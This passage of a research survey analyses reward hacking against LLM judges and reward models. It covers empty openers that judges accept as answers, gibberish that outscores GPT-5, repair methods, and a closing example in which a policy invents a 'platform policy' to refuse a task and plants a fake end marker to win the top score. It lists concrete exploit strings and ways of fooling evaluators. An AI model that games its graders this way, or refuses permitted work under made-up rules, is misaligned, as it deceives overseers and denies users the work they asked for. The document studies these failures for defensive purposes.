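Developers can also update the filters during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) introduces penalties step by step as a policy trains against a reward model. At step 30, for example, it added one penalty for restating a client's feelings too much before asking a question in a counselling task, and another for padding a story by repeating its plot. In some cases, the method dropped a penalty and later reintroduced it. A behaviour may therefore return after its penalty is removed, so a filter that no longer flags anything may still be needed.

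## Language-model judges that accept "Solution" as an answer

Policies have earned high rewards from LLM judges with text that contains no answer, even though these judges can respond to what a text means and so could reject empty text that a repetition or gibberish filter lets through.

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described one such run. An LLM judge graded the solutions of a policy that was being trained to solve problems. Training went well until the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, as if the policy had mastered mathematics. The solutions started sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them a 100% probability of being correct. Karpathy attributed this to the judge never having seen such text in training.

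Karpathy didn't name the models or give any data, so outsiders can't check how often the failure occurred or what else changed in the run. An experiment with published data had a similar result, except that the policy's text was good English.

### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge's task was easier than in most of the earlier cases because it received a correct reference answer along with the question and the policy's response, and only had to decide whether the response's final answer matched it. The policy received a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

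During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the KL divergence rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. Its entire response to 94.3% of them was "Thought Process:". Another 3% of the responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were variants of that sentence. None of these openers contains an answer, but the judge accepted about 90% of the responses.

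The paper calls this run "collapsed", but the reward was high, so it was an exploit as well as a case of mode collapse. The reward didn't push the policy back towards answering because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, a yes/no reward is the same for a correct response and a wrong one that the judge accepts. An opener, like the Sudoku grids ending in 7, is also easier to produce than a solution.

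The run did have a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, but KL penalties are weak against very short outputs. Suppose the original model would have given "Thought Process:" as its complete response once in a million times. Always writing it then has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, which costs 0.14 points. With a 90% acceptance rate, the opener still earns 0.76 on average. It therefore beats honest answering unless the judge accepts more than 76% of the honest answers. (This leaves out the rescaling of rewards in the actual run.)

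### Ten empty responses and ten judges

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten fixed responses. Four were a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", and three were the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the ten answers any question, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

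The questions came from five test sets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH and AIME contain harder mathematics, and the other two cover many subjects. The table gives each judge's false positive rate in per cent, averaged over the ten responses. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one test set.

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest single rate |
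|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
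| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models fine-tuned for judging. All ten judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current judges.

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the bare word "Solution" as a correct answer for 90.5% of questions, GPT-4o for 40.1%, o1 for 29.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 5.9%. Several judges mostly rejected meaningless answers on some test sets. Only Multi-sub RM did so on all five, and even it accepted a blank space for 11.5% of the NaturalReasoning questions.

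For a training reward, the last column matters more than the averages, because a policy needs only one response that works. General-Verifier accepted "Solution" for fewer than 1% of questions on every test set, but it accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the AIME questions. A developer who tested only "Solution" would miss this weakness, and a policy that sometimes begins with "Thought process:" could then find it during training.

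### Judges that supply the missing answer

The general-purpose judges were explicitly instructed to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models ignore the empty response, solve the question themselves, and output YES when their own answer matches the reference. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did this openly.

Removing the question from the prompt prevents the judge from solving it, and this almost eliminated false positives in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so self-solving can't be the whole explanation. Removing the question also works poorly for open-ended subjects, where a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

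The hypothesis may also explain why asking judges to reason before their verdict can raise their false positive rate. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, its false positive rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The reasoning may have given the small model the chance to solve the problem. But the same procedure cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the multi-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, so the effect depends on the judge and the subject.

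If self-solving were the main cause, judges should also be easier to fool on easy questions. Qwen2.5-72B fits this pattern, since it was fooled more often on school arithmetic than on AIME. LLaMA3-70B doesn't, because it was fooled most often on AIME, the hardest mathematics set.

### What filters and a minimum length would change

Repetition filters miss both the longer openers and a bare "Solution" because such short outputs contain almost nothing that could repeat. The longer openers also contain nothing that a gibberish detector should flag.

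A perplexity ceiling doesn't help, because language models assign a high probability to solutions beginning like this. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) measured the perplexity of the ten responses as continuations of each question. For each question, the lowest of the ten perplexities was between about 1 and 100, well within the range of ordinary text.

Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" is different, because a filter that checks for repeated characters in a sliding window would catch it. A filter that counts repeated words would miss it, because the string is one odd word at the end of a normal solution.

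The policy in the collapsed run gave the same response to 94% of its questions, so a developer who plotted response length or read a handful of outputs would easily have noticed the failure. A check for identical responses to different questions would also have caught it, although the policy might then have rotated among several openers.

A minimum length of 50 tokens would have removed the reward from every response in Zhao and colleagues' published list. It would also reject "12" or "C" when that is the complete, correct answer, unless the task requires the policy to show its working. More importantly, a minimum length doesn't require the response to contain an answer. The policy could restate the question at length, describe a plan and stop. It could also write a persuasive full-length answer that is wrong.

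Li and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used General-Verifier as a training reward. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 responses in each run were false positives. Some of the accepted solutions broke off or never gave an answer. General-Verifier generated an answer that the response had not given, in its own explanation, and then accepted the response. A minimum length does not stop a policy from writing a long solution that breaks off before the answer.

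Another option is to pass only the final answer to the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the judges receive the contents of the last answer box, or the last 1,000 characters if there is no box. Exploits can still fit in that space, including a single curly bracket, "C'est correct", a claim of correctness wrapped in HTML tags, and "Final Decision: Yes" repeated five times. A trigram filter would flag only the last of these, because just 3 of its 13 trigrams are distinct. A minimum length for the whole response wouldn't help either, since the policy could write any amount of text before the box.

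### Retraining the judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues fixed the judge instead of filtering the policy's text. They started with the 160,000 examples that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. Each consists of a question, a reference answer, a response and a YES or NO label. They then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each solution. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini wrote that, to solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO and made sure that none of the ten test responses was among them.

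Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples produced the judge Master-RM-7B. The table compares it with the original Qwen model and with Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model. Agreement with people is measured by Cohen's kappa on 500 responses, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. VerifyBench and its harder version are public tests of judging accuracy.

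| Judge | Fine-tuning examples | Average false positive rate | Highest single rate | Agreement with people | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none for judging | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 160,000 and 20,000 truncated | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.5% | 84.4% |

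The repair worked on the tested responses without clear harm to ordinary judging. It also generalised somewhat, since false positive rates fell for bare punctuation marks even though the truncated sentences contained none. A 32-billion-parameter version had an average false positive rate of 0.8%, with a maximum of 5.4%.

Most of the improvement, however, came before the truncated answers were added. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples had already cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, though part of that drop may be due to a different prompt. The labels for those examples came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same judge that had accepted "Thought Process:". Its labels were still good enough because the examples were real attempts at an answer, and on such responses its agreement with people was 0.88.

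### New strings against the repaired judges

Zhao and colleagues chose the ten responses before they trained Master-RM, so the test doesn't show what a new search would find. Karpathy told Patel that adding "dhdhdhdh" to a judge's training data with a score of zero produces a new model with infinitely many adversarial examples of its own. The "fooling" class for images had the same problem. Karpathy thought new examples would probably become harder to find with each round.

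Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. They collected short strings that language models are likely to write and used each one as the entire response. The false positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four test sets.

That figure counts a question as a failure if *any* string in a large pool fools the judge. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the best single string worked on 32.7% of questions, the best 70 together on 71.0%, and all 936 together on 99.9%. Counted the same way, the ten responses from Zhao and colleagues averaged between 54% and 72% on three of the test sets and 97% on GSM8K. The larger pools found more weaknesses, but a policy that settled on one string would usually earn much less reward than the pooled rate implies.

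Some individual strings were still very effective. Qwen3-30B accepted the response "Okay," for 85% of MATH questions and 87% of GSM8K questions, although it rejected at least 98% of ordinary wrong answers.

The repaired judge did much better. This table gives the false positive rates of Master-RM-7B and Multi-sub RM against the new strings, again counting a question as a false positive if the judge accepted any of the strings.

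| Judge | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 2.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 2.3% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 2.3% |

The rates for Master-RM-7B are low, but higher than the 0.02% or less that Li and colleagues measured with the original ten responses. Master-RM-7B's rates are also almost the same as Multi-sub RM's, so the 20,000 truncated answers added very little protection against new strings beyond what ordinary fine-tuning had achieved. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to a wrong answer instead of using them alone, neither judge accepted any of the 200 responses tested.

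These rates may be too optimistic, because the strings came from searches on other models, not on Master-RM itself. General-Verifier, for example, accepted new strings for fewer than 4% of questions on every test set, yet every training run against it collapsed.

The two papers also disagree about General-Verifier and Omni-Judge. Zhao and colleagues measured rates of up to 87% and 54% for the ten responses, while Li and colleagues measured less than 1% for both judges on the same responses. Differences in the prompt or in how the researchers read the verdict could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer should measure the rate with the exact set-up that will supply the reward.

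Li and colleagues also tested whether filtering would be enough by discarding every string that contained a special formatting marker, a role name such as "assistant", or a word such as "answer" or "yes". Omni-Judge's rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Ordinary text could fool Qwen3-30B, and any filter that removed ordinary text would also remove honest answers.

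### Training against a retrained judge

A fixed list of strings can't show what a policy will find for itself, so Li and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, against two versions of Qwen3-30B: the original and one they had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, half of them labelled NO. The NO examples included strings from their pool and realistic wrong answers. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 responses. They counted a run as a collapse if at least 200 of its responses were false positives.

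| Training questions | Judge | Average false positives per run | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | original | 655 | 5 of 10 |
| MATH | retrained | 42 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K | original | 665 | 3 of 10 |
| GSM8K | retrained | 27 | 0 of 10 |

The averages for the original judge depend heavily on a few bad runs. One GSM8K run had 5,629 false positives. The number of collapsed runs is a steadier measure, and it was clearly lower for the retrained judge.

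In one MATH run with the original judge, the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps. By step 167, it was answering a question about divisors with "AuthProvider" more than 30 times in a row. The judge made up the right answer, 120, and accepted the response. This is the closest published parallel to Karpathy's story. A few steps later, the policy was writing empty responses, which the judge also accepted. Of the run's 216 false positives, 200 were empty or nearly so. Across all 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of false positives were empty. A repetition filter would have caught "AuthProvider" but not the empty responses.

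Li and colleagues aimed the retraining at other strings, but it cut the number of empty false positives from 11,594 to 74. A repair can therefore prevent failures that weren't in its training data, and Karpathy's view that each repair leaves new failures is too pessimistic if it means otherwise. Even with the original judge, 12 of the 20 runs went through all 500 steps without collapsing, which doesn't fit his estimate that one can train against an LLM judge for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100.

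On the main point, though, the results support him. Li and colleagues repeated their search with a different random seed and found 3,954 new strings. On 10.3% of questions, at least one of these strings fooled the retrained Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.4% for an earlier set also kept out of its training. Failures had become rarer and harder to find, as he had expected, but had not disappeared. Li and colleagues did not test several rounds of searching and retraining.

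Whether a 10% false positive rate matters depends on how often the policy can earn reward in other ways. A policy whose honest answers are accepted half the time would lose reward by switching to a string that works on one question in ten. On questions the policy can't solve, however, the string may be the only response that earns any reward. In the experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a kind of exploit that makes up 4% of the policy's responses and has a 10% chance of acceptance is rewarded about once per training step, which can be enough for training to reinforce it.

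The policy was tiny and the questions were all mathematical, which limits how far these runs generalise. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge had between 96 and 191 false positives each, so none reached the threshold for collapse. A stronger policy gains less from the exploit when it can often get the reward by answering correctly. But the policy in the original "Thought Process:" run also had 7 billion parameters, and it stopped answering altogether.

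### Judges from 2026

There is less evidence about current judges. Li and colleagues left out proprietary systems, and the Qwen3-30B version they tested dates from July 2025. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* includes the newer Qwen3.6. It also required a held-out judge to accept at least one of its empty or unsupported strings about 10% of the time, so the judges that met this condition still have the problem. This requirement doesn't give a rate for any particular model.

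*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares newer models on ordinary judging. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.5 made no errors, and accuracy was 99.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 97.2% for GLM-5.3, 96.8% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 94.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred, they were always too lenient. The prompt could matter more than the model. A longer one cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy to 82.3%, mostly because the model began to reject correct answers.

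A judge with high accuracy of this kind can still accept "Solution" as an answer. Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% on VerifyBench but accepted two-thirds of the empty responses that Zhao and colleagues gave it. A developer using a newer judge as a reward would have to test it separately on empty responses, openers and bare claims of correctness.

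## Gibberish that a leading reward model scores above GPT-5's answers

A reward model's score has no upper limit, unlike a yes/no verdict, so gibberish can score far above a good answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce such gibberish for two reward models. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models pick out the better response.

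### How the search leaves ordinary language

A language model's vocabulary is a numbered list of tokens. The model outputs a sequence of numbers, and a program called a tokenizer looks them up to produce text. Zhang and colleagues changed this lookup so that a fluent response from the policy reached the reward model as nonsense.

In one version, Qwen3-8B wrote the responses, and the researchers looked up its token IDs in the Llama reward model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary is larger, so any ID beyond the end of Llama's was changed to Llama's last ID. In the other version, the policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares the reward model's vocabulary. The researchers shuffled that vocabulary once before training, so each token always turned into the same other token, as in a substitution cipher.

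For each training prompt, the policy wrote eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The reward model scored the remapped version of each response alongside the original prompt. If a remapped version scored above the average for its group of eight, training made the policy's original tokens more probable. The search therefore needed only the reward model's scores, not access to its internals.

Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on 10,000 real user prompts and tested them on 100 others, including factual questions and requests for stories and opinions. They compared each of the eight responses per prompt with one GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. They also scored sequences of 2,048 random tokens.

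| Text scored | Llama reward model: average score | Llama: share above GPT-5 | Qwen reward model: average score | Qwen: share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

For the Qwen reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, they swapped the roles of the two policies.

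With the shuffled vocabulary, the Llama reward model scored the gibberish an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size implies about a 1 in 260 billion chance that GPT-5's answer is the better response.

Zhang and colleagues did not have people rate the responses, but judging by the printed examples, they are almost certainly useless. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The policy's response repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

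The margins were smaller on the Qwen reward model. With the shuffled vocabulary, 57 of 800 responses failed to beat GPT-5's answer, and 48 of those 57 came from six prompts. Failure therefore depended mostly on the prompt, perhaps because GPT-5's answers to those six scored unusually high.

### What the random tokens and the training curve show

The low scores for random tokens show that these reward models don't give high scores to everything unfamiliar. The shuffled-vocabulary responses also scored low before training, averaging −18.15 on the Llama reward model, and only 9 of 800 beat GPT-5's answer. During training, the shuffle stayed fixed while the policy changed, and the average rose to +43.78. So the reward model's scores for nonsense span more than 60 points, and training found a kind of nonsense that scores near the top of that range.

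The search could start from such poor responses because each one was compared only with the other seven for the same prompt. If eight nonsense responses score between −20 and −16, training still favours the one at −16.

These comparisons don't show which features of the gibberish raise the score. The trained responses are repetitive, whereas 2,048 random draws from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens contain hardly any repeats. It would help to also score random phrases repeated many times and the trained responses with their tokens shuffled, but Zhang and colleagues report neither control.

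They tested the effect of length using the mismatched vocabularies and the Llama reward model. They cut the responses off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what remained. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and the average stayed below that of GPT-5's answers at every length up to 1,792 tokens. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about +7 to more than +30.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the high score depends on the sequence's length. But cutting a response also removes its ending, and reward models usually compute the score from the network's state at the last token. The final 256 tokens might therefore contain a pattern that also works at other lengths, which could be tested simply by scoring those tokens on their own. Training also scored only complete responses, so the policy was never optimized to make shorter pieces score well. A limit of 1,792 tokens would have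 stopped these particular responses from scoring well, but a policy trained under that limit might have learned shorter ones that did.

### Whether an ordinary training run would get there

The results show that high-scoring gibberish exists and that a search can find it from scores alone. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the remapping kept the policy away from readable text. The policy would have had to learn to reverse the lookup to send the reward model an English sentence. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers that already score well, so it may find readable exploits first.

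An experiment in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) supports this. They trained a policy against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The policy often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Only 1.3% of test prompts led to a response that scored above average on the reward model but about two standard deviations below average on the gold model.

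Zhang and colleagues also used no KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.01, a penalty would cancel a 26-point lead if the gibberish added more than about 1.3 nats per token to the KL divergence. Random tokens add almost 12 nats each, but text repeating in a tight loop could add much less than 1.3.

They didn't try any filters either, so the following is inferred from the printed examples. A repetition filter would probably catch all of them, as would a mixed-language detector. A perplexity ceiling is less certain to work, because the repeated parts are easy to predict. Even a rough length check would be enough for the story, since five sentences don't need hundreds of tokens.

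Removing special tokens should also help with the mismatched vocabularies. A printed response to a question about graduate student life consists largely of one reserved token, a placeholder that ordinary text doesn't contain. It is probably the last entry in Llama's vocabulary, which replaced every out-of-range token number from Qwen. If so, the remapping made it very easy for the policy to produce a token that the reward model had rarely or never seen in training. This can't be the main reason for the vulnerability, though, because the shuffled vocabulary didn't have this problem and led to even higher scores.

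If these filters were part of the reward, training would also push the model toward text that passes them. Nobody has measured how much of the 26-point lead would remain.

### Adversarial training of the reward model

A developer can also try to correct the reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on the gibberish they found, but leave this to future work. Bukharin and colleagues had already tried the general approach with text closer to ordinary language.

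Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. As long as the target model's score r₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt, the policy's reward is

r₁ − λr₂,

where r₂ is the second model's score and λ is between 8 and 12. If r₁ is too low, the policy receives a much lower reward. The large λ matters because two models can both rate a good response highly and still disagree about how good it is. In a test with a gold reward model, the attack succeeded on 93% of training prompts under a strict definition of success. The rate was only 16% when both reward models had equal weight.

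Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM to attack three of the strongest reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the policy's response above an alternative that human annotators preferred.

| Target reward model | Exploit found | Success rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long response | 83% |
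| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% |

The annotators judged only 50 samples per method, and LLM judges sometimes disagreed with them. With Llama 405B as the judge, the success rate for the 70-billion-parameter model was 24%. Some of the same text may have fooled this judge.

To repair the reward model, they added about 1,000 comparisons to the original training data. Each comparison paired an ordinary response that scored above average, labelled as better, with an adversarial response, labelled as worse. This required no new human labels. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process.

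After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, barely changed (84.0% against 83.3%). In the experiments with a gold reward model, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that training could continue longer before it did damage.

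The repair tripled the GPU time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial comparisons made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. Adv-RM also can't find a bad response that both reward models score highly, because it searches for responses that the two models score differently.

The attack's failure after two rounds is limited evidence, because a different or stronger attack might still work. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested several kinds of attack. They started with comparisons that the reward model got right, then edited the worse response for up to 512 steps to try to make it score above the better one. They also inserted unrelated sentences into good responses and counted how often the score rose.

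The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained with a combination of character and word edits, token swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the model's internal representation of the text. The averages count a failed attack as 512 steps.

| Attack | Success, ordinary model | Success, repaired model | Average steps, ordinary | Average steps, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
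| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

The repair helped least against the plausible word swaps, the only attack in the table not used in its training. Those swaps tend to produce much more readable text than the other edits, which often produce nonsense. A repair can therefore make a reward model harder to exploit with gibberish while giving almost no protection against more readable exploits.

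Tamber and colleagues also found that a weak test can make a repair look much better than it is. Random edits fooled a repaired version of a search engine's text-scoring model in 9% of cases under a limited search, and in 78% when the search used more candidates and more steps.

Using a larger reward model didn't reliably help either. In attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, including the Llama model from the gibberish experiment, random edits succeeded against 86% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% for the 3-billion and 84% for the 8-billion.

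Repaired reward models still led to somewhat better policies. An LLM judge preferred the policy trained against a repaired model in about 46% of comparisons and the policy trained against an ordinary one in 39–43%, with the rest tied. The policies trained against repaired models also stayed closer to their starting point.

*HARVE* (2026) proposes a way to repair a reward model without retraining it. A reward model typically computes its score as w·h, where h is a vector representing the response and w is a fixed vector of weights. The method compares h for matched good and exploitative responses to find directions associated with exploits, then removes those directions from w. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the new weights are w − UUᵀw. The paper reports better robustness across eight reward models with no loss of general ability. But the developer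 needs examples of an exploit to find its direction, so the repair would not affect an exploit that raises the score through other directions.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble of reward models might reject an exploit that only one of them overrates. *Helping or Herding?* tested this with reward models that differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining or fine-tuning.

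The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data but often chose different responses. Given 64 summaries of a Reddit post, pairs of the largest models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary 26% of the time, while pairs that shared a seed did so 43% of the time.

Averaging five reward models improved the selected summaries. A larger reward model preferred the selected summaries to the original policy's 85.3% of the time when a single model was used, 87.3% with five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% with five that had different pretraining seeds. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors, making all three percentages too high.

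Reinforcement learning against the ensembles still produced exploits that every member rewarded. A chat policy learned to write lists in roughly 50% of its responses, though only about 8% of the responses in the training comparisons had that format. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. Repetition and gibberish filters would not remove these outputs, because they are readable and a list or a short summary is sometimes appropriate.

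Shared errors are hard to detect because they cause no disagreement among the models. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores alone cannot reveal them. In a simplified form of their argument, model j gives a response the score q + eⱼ, where q is the response's true quality and eⱼ is the model's error. If q were lower by some amount h and every error were higher by h, all the scores would be the same. A developer therefore needs outside evidence of quality, such as results from a program that checks answers.

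Afrin and Shihab also measured how much independent information an ensemble contained. In one test, four reward models reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have. In another, five judges scored 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem. Picking the attempt with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct attempt. The ensemble did slightly better than its average member, but none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

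An ensemble might more easily reject gibberish found by searching against one reward model, because the patterns could be specific to that model. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the Qwen reward model scores the gibberish found against the Llama one. Suppose Qwen scored it −7.94, the same as random tokens. The average of the two raw scores would be +17.9, still above the +12.8 for GPT-5's answers, because the Llama score is so high. Taking the lower of the two scores would instead rank a typical GPT-5 answer, at +8.12, above the gibberish, at −7.94. But a new search could optimise the lower score directly, and would succeed if it found gibberish that both models overrate.

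## Readable outputs that pass the filters and still miss the goal

Outputs that exploit the classifier can also be fluent, varied and of normal length. Repetition and gibberish filters have little to detect in these outputs, so a developer has to consider how the exploit relates to the intended goal.

An exploit is weakly related to the goal if it can accompany a good answer. For example, confident phrasing may earn extra points, but the solution can still be correct. An exploit is unrelated if the output does nothing towards the goal, like the text that was neither true nor false in the search with CREAK labels. It is harmful if the output works against the goal, for instance by misleading the user. A response that is entirely gibberish can't be weakly related, because it leaves no room for a correct answer. Fluent text can fall into any of these grades, and the fluent but irregular text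 that T1's policy wrote is hard to grade without reading it.

### A gold-standard judge and the judges trained to imitate it

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores makes a better training reward. As in the 2022 experiments on over-optimisation, a stronger model stood in for human opinion. This gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 0 to 9. Its prompt marked where each response started and ended. Because policies in preliminary runs had produced text crafted to win a high score, the prompt also told the judge to treat any such text as very poor.

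The judges that supplied the training reward were smaller Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They learned from about 164,000 examples labelled by the gold-standard judge. Ordinary judges learned to output a score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

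1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

where s is the gold-standard judge's score and ŝ is the trained judge's score. A judge that was off by three points therefore still earned 0.89.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. They scored the policies on 1,000 new instructions, using both the training judge and the gold-standard judge.

Most policies trained with ordinary judges eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their own training judge. The gold-standard judge's scores first rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent it either. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

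The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 100 is perfect agreement), alongside the gold-standard judge's scores for the resulting policies.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14B | 87.8 | low |
| Ordinary, 14B, with a scoring guide for each instruction | 89.7 | low |
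| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | high |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | high |
| Reasoning, 4B, without the imitation stage | 85.1 | low |
| Reasoning, 8B, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | low |

Agreement on ordinary responses didn't predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement, which received scoring guides written by the gold-standard judge, still led to low scores. The third and last rows have almost the same agreement but opposite results, which suggests that the better result came from learning from the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Reward hacking was also more severe with judges that had learned from very short reasoning, about 43 tokens instead of 982.

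### A refusal that earned the top score

Liu and colleagues found the same trick in all 100 responses they inspected from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, so these scores alone were not enough to show that the reasoning judges had worked.

In one example, the user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refuses, saying that "platform policy" forbids writing text. It then writes a false end-of-response marker, followed by a note that the response "correctly refused the task". After that, it invents a rule against essays, personal development plans and questions about which habits to change, and repeats for the rest of the output that the request breaks this rule.

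The gold-standard judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the response a 9. Its reasoning was that the essay was disallowed, so a refusal was correct, and that there was no adversarial content. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's prompt several times, including with rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

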